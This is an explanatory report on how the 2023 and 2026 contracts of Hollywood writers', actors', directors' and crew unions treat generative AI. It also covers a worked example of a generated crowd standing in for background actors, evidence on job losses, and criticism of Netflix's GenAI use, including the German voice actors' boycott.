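AI was a central issue in the 2023 strikes by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The strikes shut down the industry for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Writers could return to work on September 27, and their settlement allowed the WGA to challenge the use of members' existing work to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023). The contract ran until May 1, 2026, according to the union's summary, reprinted in Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* (2023).

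Under that contract, text from an AI model does not count as literary material or source material. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to turn into a script, it must tell the writer that AI generated it, and it cannot use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it. Studios can still generate drafts, but these terms remove much of the financial reason to do so.

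The actors' settlement dealt mainly with digital replicas of real performers. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that a producer needs the performer's consent to use a replica in scenes the performer did not play. The producer must give the performer a reasonably specific description of the use, and the performer must sign that section separately.

Pay depends on how long the performer would have worked in person. If a replica appears in scenes that would have taken an actor two days to film, the producer generally owes two days' pay, plus any residuals, which actors receive when a title is shown again. An actor whose fee already covers those days gets nothing extra. SAG-AFTRA's example is a performer with a major role in an hour-long programme who works three days and whose replica does the equivalent of three more.

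The contract treats a synthetic performer differently because there is no real person to ask. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the text of the agreement, applies the term only to a character with no human voice in a role for which the production employs no real performer.

A producer who used a synthetic performer in place of an actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". The rule did not cover conventional computer-generated imagery or non-human characters. A producer also needed a real actor's consent if the prompt included the actor's name and a facial feature, and that feature was recognisable in the result. Consent was not required under this test if a model produced a recognisable feature without such a prompt.

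### What writers, actors and directors agreed in 2026

The three main creative unions all ratified four-year contracts in 2026. TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (2026) reports that 90.4 per cent of voting WGA members and 91.42 per cent of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved their contracts.

The writers kept all their protections from 2023 and added one about AI training. According to WGA (2026), a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The contract does not set a payment.

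The changes for actors are more extensive. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the union's terms, which took effect on July 1. Producers can now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage without a scan, and the contract makes clear that such a replica carries the same protections as a scanned one. Producers who ask to scan someone must have a business reason they can state, although they do not have to volunteer it. They cannot use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

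Since July, producers who use a replica they did not create, such as one an actor already owns, must pay at least the union's daily rate for performers. Before then, the parties could agree on any price.

Producers will also need an on-screen actor's consent to use the actor's replica to perform the same role in another language, which they have been able to do without asking. The change applies to productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027, so a Netflix film shot in early 2027 can still use the old rule. The performer who would have recorded the Portuguese or Korean dialogue gets no say in the decision.

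On synthetic performers, producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, beyond what a replica of a real performer could provide. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define that phrase. Lower cost alone seems a weak justification, since it adds nothing to the film itself, but an arbitrator may eventually have to decide. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than the wage a human would have earned.

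The actors also won notice of some training licences, but only when an unaffiliated company pays a producer for material to train a publicly available commercial system. Netflix owns InterPositive and does not plan to sell its tools, so training InterPositive's models on a production's dailies would not seem to trigger the clause. Other terms, including those on replicas, could still apply to what the models produce.

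The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents more than 19,500 directors and members of their teams, according to the Miami Herald. Its contract reaffirms that a person must do its members' work and gives directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). The union's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), summarizes the rule as "footage is footage". An employer must consult the director before using generative AI in a picture's creative elements. Studios must also tell directors, while negotiating their employment, whether and how a project will use AI, according to TheWrap.

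These terms matter for shots that vendors make months after filming. They give directors a contractual right to be consulted, so a director can object to a generated battle but has no right under them to refuse it. The terms also do little for an artist whose hours fall because the director likes the generated version.

Studios would not agree to share revenue from public AI models. According to TheWrap, they argued that licensing to AI companies was not yet a real source of income. Disney's planned deal with OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year, after OpenAI closed its video service Sora.

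### Film crews and animators

Most of the unionised crew on an American production belong to the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), whose local branches cover editors, art directors, set decorators and many other crafts. Its main agreement with the studios runs until July 31, 2027, and the AI terms in it are two years older than the actors'.

IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) says that when an employer assigns an employee to use an AI system, the work stays under the union contract. An editor who generates a missing shot therefore keeps union pay and conditions. Employers cannot require employees to write prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee. They must also protect employees from liability for using the systems, except for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. This protection would matter if a generated image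 led to a copyright claim.

IATSE's *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement* recognizes producers' right to use AI but requires them to negotiate over the effects on employees if the union asks. It also extends older clauses on technological change to cover AI in crafts that lacked such clauses. However, a temporary test of an AI system under working conditions does not count as a technological change, so a studio can try a tool on real work before those clauses apply.

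The Animation Guild, an IATSE branch, won weaker terms than many of its members wanted. Its 2024 contract requires written notice when a studio plans to use GenAI and lets employees propose other tools. According to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*, animators cannot opt out of using GenAI or stop studios from training models on their work. The right to propose other tools would be of little use at a studio like INKubator, which Netflix's job listing called "GenAI-native".

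Cartoon Brew reported that 76.1 per cent of voters approved the deal, compared with 99 per cent for the WGA's in 2023. The director Michael Rianda, who served on the guild's AI committee, objected that it set no minimum crew sizes to protect jobs. The guild had secured minimums only for writers. Matt Braly, who created the series *Amphibia*, pointed to a gap between crafts that would let a studio give a storyboard artist an AI-written script and expect the artist to fix it while drawing, for no extra pay. The guild said union contracts alone could not solve the problem.

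### A generated crowd in place of 200 background actors

Suppose a scripted Netflix series is filming a street protest in Los Angeles. The producers planned to hire 200 background actors for an eight-hour day but now want to generate the crowd with an AI model. The SAG-AFTRA television and film contract applies, and since July 1 its minimum for a background actor has been $231 for eight hours (Hochfeld, 2026, *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract*). Hiring all 200 at that rate would cost $46,200, before overtime, benefits and allowances.

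The contract does not protect all 200 jobs, though. Producers now have to apply union terms to at most 26 background actors on a television programme and 85 on a cinema film. Hochfeld reports that the higher limit also applies to streaming projects that cost at least $30 million and run for at least 85 minutes.

| Type of production | Jobs under union terms | Minimum pay for those jobs | Jobs above the limit |
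|---|---|---|---|
| Television series | 26 | $6,006 | 174 |
| Cinema film or large streaming film | 85 | $19,635 | 115 |

The series' producers could hire 26 people for the crowd and generate the other 174, or 87 per cent, without breaking the staffing rule. Producers of a large film could generate more than half of the crowd.

What else the producers owe depends on how they make the extra people. If they copied the 26 filmed actors into other parts of the same street, a technique called tiling, they would owe nothing more under the union's rules on background replicas, which expressly exclude tiling.

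The producers might instead scan the 26 actors and place their digital replicas in a later scene that the actors did not film. They would need each actor's consent and would have to give 48 hours' notice of the scan, or notice at the time of booking if that was later. The scan counts as working time, and anyone who comes in only to be scanned earns a full day's pay. The producers pay nothing extra to use a replica as a background figure in the same series, but they cannot use it to avoid hiring that actor for work they would otherwise have offered. Using it in a different series requires new consent and a separate fee of at least the daily minimum.

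The contract is least clear about crowds of invented people. The synthetic performer clause applies when a producer replaces "a performer" who would have worked under the contract, but elsewhere the contract refers to performers and background actors separately. The union could argue that a protester in such a crowd is a human role and that it was entitled to notice and bargaining. The producers could answer that the clause covers only speaking and other principal parts. No publicly known arbitration decision has settled this point.

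The same uncertainty applies if a producer wants to generate all 200. The staffing rule forbids "digital replication of background actors" in place of those the contract requires, and SAG-AFTRA tells members in its guide that producers still have to hire humans for those jobs. But an invented protester does not replicate anyone. The rule also refers to scenes "to be photographed", which may exclude an establishing shot generated by a model without any filming. If the producer used conventional CGI for the crowd, the synthetic performer clause would not apply.

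A smaller crowd also means less work for the crew, because fewer extras need costumes, make-up, meals and direction from assistant directors. Under the new contract, a union background actor who has a costume fitting on an earlier day must receive at least three hours' pay, or about $87, so a crowd in period costume costs more than one in modern clothes. IATSE could ask to negotiate over the effect on its members, and the DGA contract requires producers to consult the director, but neither union's contract requires producers to compensate costume fitters who lose work as a result.

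### Productions and effects companies outside the contracts

If the same protest is in a Brazilian series that a local company makes in São Paulo with a local cast, the American contracts generally do not apply to the crowd. Brazilian law and any local agreements determine what the extras must receive. Netflix's rules on consent still cover recognisable replicas, but they do not set a wage or a minimum number of extras. *Glory* and *Brasil 70*, which probably used the tools for crowds, both come from outside the United States.

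An American star in the Brazilian series might still have union protection, since SAG-AFTRA tells its members to work under a union contract anywhere in the world. Protection is less certain for directors. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports that the DGA sought wider coverage for members working overseas but got only further meetings and a bulletin telling producers not to discriminate against them.

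Foreign workers can negotiate similar terms. Employees of the animation studio Titmouse in Canada won a contract under which jobs that use GenAI remain union jobs and using GenAI does not reduce anyone's pay or credit. *AI Protections Summary* describes the terms as in step with those of the Animation Guild and other IATSE branches. But they cover only one employer and do not protect artists at companies without a union.

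Effects artists are in the weakest position, although Netflix's GenAI work is most concentrated in post-production. Many work for outside vendors with no union contract, often in countries with lower wages or generous tax credits. When a Los Angeles production sends a crowd shot to a vendor in Mumbai or Vancouver, the IATSE contract requires the employer to tell the union in advance only if the contract covers the work, and the notice does not stop the transfer. The rule against prompts that displace a colleague protects only "covered" employees, so it does not help the vendor's artists either.

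Netflix owns Eyeline, but that alone does not establish whether a union covers the artists who made Netflix's GenAI shots. Coverage depends on where each group of artists works and whether it has a union contract, and Netflix is not known to have published either detail.

### What the employment figures can show

No known public count shows how many film jobs GenAI eliminated or created in 2025 or 2026. Employment has clearly fallen in parts of the American industry, but several other causes were already reducing it.

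In 2025, the Writers Guild of America West (WGA) reported that its members held 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 1,319 (42 per cent) fewer than in the season before. A long strike took up part of that season, and streaming services had begun to order fewer series. GenAI is a poor explanation for most of the fall, because the writers' new contract had just removed the main savings from AI-written scripts. The WGA blames the job losses on an "industry contraction" in its 2026 summary.

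Crew work fell sharply in the same period, and IATSE's 2024 deal made exceptions to its benefit rules as a result. It credited members with a full pension year if they had worked as few as 65 hours in 2023, and cut the days needed for a qualifying year of holiday pay from 100 to 40. Sarandos announced the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix series later, in July 2025.

FilmLA, which coordinates filming permits in Los Angeles, counted 19,694 days of location shooting there in 2025, 16 per cent fewer than in 2024. The figure excludes work on certified soundstages and does not count jobs. Productions moving elsewhere could explain the fall. The unions hope to address that problem with a federal tax incentive, which the studios promised in the DGA deal to lobby for. GenAI can also reduce location shooting, as Kang says it did for *The Gulf of Aden*, but it would account for a large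 share of the fall only if many productions had already changed how they film.

Mergers can also reduce jobs, because combined studios often close duplicate departments and order fewer titles, whatever tools they use. In 2026, while Paramount and Warner Bros. were considering a merger, the directors prepared for such deals by negotiating a rule that protects residuals when a film moves from one streaming service to another.

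A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the causes need separating. Suppose a city has 1,000 effects artists and later has 650. If commissioning fell by 20 per cent and a tenth of the remaining work moved abroad, the number of jobs would be

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 720

without any change in technology. Those two causes explain 280 of the 350 lost jobs. AI might explain some or all of the other 70, but so might a merger. Anyone who attributed the whole loss to AI would overstate its effect at least fivefold.

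The best-known forecast of job losses came before most of this evidence. In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published a survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers, which the Animation Guild and other artists' groups had commissioned. Three-quarters said that GenAI had already helped their division cut, reduce or combine jobs. CVL estimated from the answers that the technology would adversely affect nearly 204,000 jobs across the entertainment industry within three years.

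The forecast period is almost over, but the forecast remains hard to check. Its estimate of 204,000 "affected" jobs could include jobs that changed or merged with others, as well as redundancies, and it covered games and music as well as film. It also relied on managers' expectations of tools that many of them had barely used. Employment has since fallen, but the strikes and the cut in commissioning would have caused a fall anyway, so this does not confirm the forecast. Employers rarely say which vacancies they left unfilled after buying software, so the lack of a confirmed total does not disprove it.

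### Netflix's answer

Netflix says GenAI helps artists do more. Gerut reports that on the July call, Sarandos said "movies are being made by people who make movies" and that AI would give them better tools. In its shareholder letter, which IBC (2026) quotes, Netflix adds that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without GenAI.

The argument is sound for those shots. The building collapse in *El Eternauta* gave Eyeline's artists work that might not otherwise have existed. Likewise, no extra loses a day's pay when AI generates a stadium crowd that a producer would have cut from the script. The production may even hire 50 extras to stand in front of the generated crowd.

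The argument does not apply to shots that GenAI makes more cheaply than people would have. The savings on those shots come mostly from artists' hours. Suppose a company uses GenAI for half of its effects work, and this halves the hours that work needs. Total hours fall by a quarter, so the company would have to make a third more effects work to keep everyone as busy as before. Netflix's plan to reinvest savings in more programmes could make up some of the lost hours, though not necessarily in the same occupations.

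The balance between added and replaced work could vary greatly by title. One production might add a generated battle that gives an artist in Vancouver two more weeks of work, while another might hire 115 fewer extras in Los Angeles. Neither change would be visible in Netflix's total spending.

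## Criticism, boycott calls and their effect

Sarandos's defence of GenAI did not convince much of the entertainment press. Several outlets criticised Netflix within days of the July letter, and The A.V. Club did the same after Lee's talk in October. The critics were mostly journalists writing under their own names. No film union, well-known director or well-known actor is known to have responded to either statement by calling for a boycott. German voice actors were already refusing work from Netflix, but over a separate dispute about AI.

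### Who objected, and where

On July 17, the day after the letter, Lucy Buglass wrote in TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (2026) that the decision would make her turn from Netflix to other streaming services. She also mentioned a reality show with an AI-generated voice of the late actor Gene Wilder, which a colleague had said went "too far". Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) told readers to prepare for "slopageddon", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI material.

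Only one call to boycott Netflix over the 300 titles has a known author. May (2026) suggested in *Hate generative AI?*, on the design site Creative Bloq, that it was "maybe" time for a boycott. There is no known petition, organiser or count of participants. Anonymous posts are even weaker evidence of support for a boycott, since one person can post many times and may not subscribe to Netflix.

The October criticism centred on secrecy and jobs. The A.V. Club said Lee had "essentially chuckled at viewers' principled stands" against AI. It pointed out that he had not listed the titles and that Kang had not mentioned the jobs behind his 40 per cent saving. It did not ask readers to cancel their subscriptions.

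Guillermo del Toro said in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI, so he was not reacting to either statement. He was refusing to use the technology himself, not asking anyone to leave Netflix, which released his *Frankenstein* that year. Netflix also listed him among the speakers at its 2025 event in Busan.

### Other campaigns against Netflix

Searches for "boycott Netflix" also bring up campaigns unrelated to AI in production. Reisinger (2018), in *Netflix Users Threaten Boycott Over Obama Content Deal*, described people posting screenshots of their cancellations after Netflix signed Barack and Michelle Obama as producers. In October 2025, Elon Musk told parents to cancel Netflix because of *Dead End: Paranormal Park*, an animated series with a transgender character. Google searches for "cancel Netflix" jumped within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Netflix Cancel Trend*.

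One earlier protest was about AI in advertising. LADbible's *Netflix viewers threaten to cancel subscriptions over new AI feature* covered complaints in May 2025 about plans to show AI-generated adverts during programmes.

| Start | Who called for it | Over what | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Users on Twitter | The Obamas' production deal | Screenshots of cancellations, no total |
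| May 2025 | Unorganised viewers | AI-generated adverts | Threats to cancel, no total |
| October 2025 | Elon Musk and others | A children's series | A jump in searches, no confirmed total of cancellations |
| Early 2026 | German voice actors | A contract clause on AI training | New German voices in at least four series |
| July 2026 | One journalist | GenAI in about 300 titles | None known |

### The German voice actors' boycott

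The voice actors' boycott, which began months before the July letter, is the only organised one in the table that concerns AI. Its participants are workers, not viewers. At the start of 2026, Netflix introduced contracts that let it train AI systems on dubbing recordings without specifying whether it would pay for this, according to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). The VDS, an association with about 600 members, objected. Its chair, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, said a large majority of voice actors had refused the terms, but she had no exact figure.

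The VDS did praise Netflix as the first streaming service to address AI in its contracts, in a statement quoted in Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*. Netflix replied in a letter that the actors had misunderstood how it meant to use the recordings. According to Lumpe, Netflix ended the letter by warning that it would show titles in Germany with subtitles instead of dubbing if the boycott continued.

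In several cases Netflix changed the voices instead. heise online's *Dispute over AI clause* cites Hopper and Eleven in the animated spin-off *Stranger Things: Tales From '85* as examples, and reports that the show's credits gave no information about the German dubbing. In August, RTL's *Staffel ruiniert?* (2026) described viewers' anger at new voices for the two leads in *My Life with the Walter Boys*. The previous actors said they had left because of the handling of AI. According to Peters's *Netflix schafft sich ab* (2026), the dispute had also led to new German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* by November 23.

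The boycott has also divided the actors. BFFS, a union with more than 4,300 members, had signed an agreement with Netflix on AI in dubbing in June 2025. BFFS (2026) describes the agreement's purpose as a reliable legal framework for combining human creativity with AI. According to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*, Netflix needs a dubbing actor's explicit and separate consent to use an AI voice based on that actor's work, even if the result does not sound like the actor. The union left payment for AI uses out of the agreement because it had no reference point for a fair rate.

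Spirit Legal, a law firm hired by the VDS, concluded that a general clause in the agreement could undermine the consent rule and was invalid under German law on standard contract terms. BFFS responded that actors who refuse the contracts on this basis lose roles and fees, and that a boycott will not stop the technology. BFFS also commissioned a review from the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, who said the firm's main conclusions rested on legal errors. Wandtke sits on the BFFS advisory board, but BFFS says he had no part in the negotiations.

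In September, Hesse (2026) reported in *Netflix unter Druck* that the VDS had asked Germany's competition authority to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position. The association was also supporting a complaint by several actors to the Berlin data protection authority.

### Secrecy, jobs, training and quality

The complaint about secrecy is hard for Netflix to answer. Because the company has named only a few of the about 300 titles, viewers who object to GenAI on principle must either cancel the service or risk watching one unknowingly. Netflix could publish a list with a sentence on how each title used GenAI, which would meet the possible objection that a bare list would not distinguish a mood board from a generated battle.

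The A.V. Club's *Netflix's CEO on AI* reported Sarandos's earlier claim that audiences "don't care" which technology a production uses. If he is right, publishing the list would do Netflix little harm. But in the experiments described earlier, people rated identical paintings lower when a label credited AI, which suggests that some viewers would care. That would give Netflix a commercial reason not to publish the list.

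Critics concerned about lost work can point to the savings, much of which would have been people's pay. Sarandos answered in July that "it takes great artists to make something great" (Bland, 2026, *Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles*). This doesn't address the number of jobs, because a film can still need a great director while employing fewer compositors. His better argument is that some productions could not have afforded the shots without AI.

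That argument depends on who decided what the production could afford. GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026) raised the possibility that Netflix used AI because of budget. Netflix agrees the budget when it commissions a series, so a shot the series "couldn't afford" may be one that Netflix chose not to fund. But every production's budget has a limit, and spending more on one documentary would leave less for another.

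The most specific allegation concerns training on artists' work. Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, obtained information from Netflix about the data it held on him. According to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026), this information allegedly shows that Netflix had trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. His lawyer says Netflix neither asked nor paid him. In November, Klemm was planning to sue.

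Netflix replied that its use of AI is legal and that it needs separate consent to use a replica of an actor's voice. That consent rule does not settle whether Netflix had permission to train on actors' recordings, because a model can learn from thousands of recordings without imitating any one speaker. In its production rules, as Willison quoted them, Netflix asks partners to choose tools that do not train on production data. This is a useful safeguard against outside suppliers, but it does little to protect a dubbing actor whose contract gives Netflix itself the right to train on that data.

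Salon's *Netflix is turning your brain to mush* (2026) made the sharpest criticism of the quality of AI imagery. It argued that a street that feels empty is preferable to one filled by AI, and that public television had depicted revolutionary America convincingly without AI. On this view, a bigger image is not necessarily better, and a limited budget can produce an honest style. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, also doubted Netflix's claim of "higher quality".

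Filmmakers who use the tools reply that they can now show things they previously couldn't, such as a battle on a documentary budget. Netflix has not published any measure of quality, and Salon did not identify a faulty shot. The critics who reviewed *14th* offer better evidence of quality because they judged particular images, but they disliked both the decision to animate the photographs and the results.

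### Effects on Netflix's policy and wording

Neither statement is known to have led Netflix to publish a list of titles, label them or tighten its production rules. In Busan in October, Netflix emphasized human work more than it had a year earlier, but other companies promoting AI had made the same change. Criticism most clearly affected Netflix's wording in May, before either statement, when the company described INKubator as "artist-led" after a report on job listings that called the studio "GenAI-native".

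The German boycott has had a more visible effect, since viewers can hear that some voices have changed. TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* gives the example of Natascha Geisler, who was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused to sign an AI clause. But supporters of the boycott wanted a different result, and the dispute over the clause was still going on in late November.

### The fall in the share price

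Netflix's shares closed at $74.35 on July 16 and fell another 8 to 9 per cent in after-hours trading once the company published its results. The letter containing the results also included the GenAI figure, so it is easy to connect that figure with the fall in the share price.

The financial news explains the fall in Netflix's stock better. Estrada's *Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings* (2026) cited concern about slowing engagement (how much people watch) and a weak forecast. Netflix expected third-quarter revenue of $12.86 billion, while analysts had expected about $13 billion. Thurrott's *Netflix Revenues Jump 13 Percent But Warning Signs Emerge* (2026) blamed the company's decision to publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice. The explanations are compatible, because investors worried about viewing had just learned they would get less information about it.

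The timing also suggests that a backlash did not cause the after-hours fall, which came on the evening of July 16, before the critical articles of the following days and nine days before May called for a boycott. The shares had already lost about a third of their value since April. Investors would normally welcome a cheaper way to make programmes, so even a fall caused by the AI announcement would not show that viewers were leaving.

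### Cancellations and viewing

There is no public evidence that GenAI caused a measurable number of cancellations. On July 13, the Wedbush analyst Alicia Reese wrote that Netflix's churn, the rate at which subscribers cancel, was among the lowest in the industry. Her note came three days before the letter, and so before the criticism.

A small boycott would be hard to detect. Spence Neumann said in July that Netflix had reached less than 45 per cent of roughly 800 million potential households, or fewer than 360 million. If one household in 1,000 left over AI, Netflix would lose at most 360,000. If 2 per cent of households normally cancelled each month, a rate assumed here for illustration, about 7.2 million would leave in an ordinary month, and the boycott would add only 5 per cent to that. Netflix had also raised its prices, which gave people another reason to leave. It stopped publishing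 quarterly subscriber totals in 2025, so outsiders cannot see the net change.

Viewing figures for the named titles are not much more useful. Netflix's report for the first half of 2026 came out on the same day as the letter and covers only the first seven days of *The American Experiment*. The next report is due in early 2027. A fall in viewing after July 16 would be hard to attribute to the criticism, because most series lose viewers after their first few weeks. A fair test would compare the series with similar documentaries released at the same time without publicity about AI.

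### What viewers say and what they do

In the British poll cited by Hannan, most people accepted AI effects but far fewer accepted generated characters. The poll measured what respondents found acceptable, which does not show whether anyone stops watching, since someone can dislike a generated character and still finish the series.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. A person asked about avoiding "AI-made films" may imagine a fully generated one like *Raphael*, so the answer would poorly predict that person's response to a drama with one generated crowd. A better question would describe how AI was used and ask whether the person would skip the title, cancel the service or do nothing.

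People are also more likely to say they will cancel than to do it. The Musk campaign had a famous leader and a simple demand, and searches for "cancel Netflix" clearly jumped. Even so, analysts expected few users to leave, according to Malik in *Netflix Retail Trader Mood Dim Over 'Cancel' Subscription Campaign*. Their forecast doesn't show how many users actually left, and some of the searches may have come from people reading about the dispute.

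Viewers have even less opportunity to act on their stated objections to GenAI, because a subscriber who wants to skip a series with generated footage first has to know which series contain it. The low number of known protests could therefore mean that viewers don't mind, that they don't know, or that they don't mind enough to give up everything else on Netflix.
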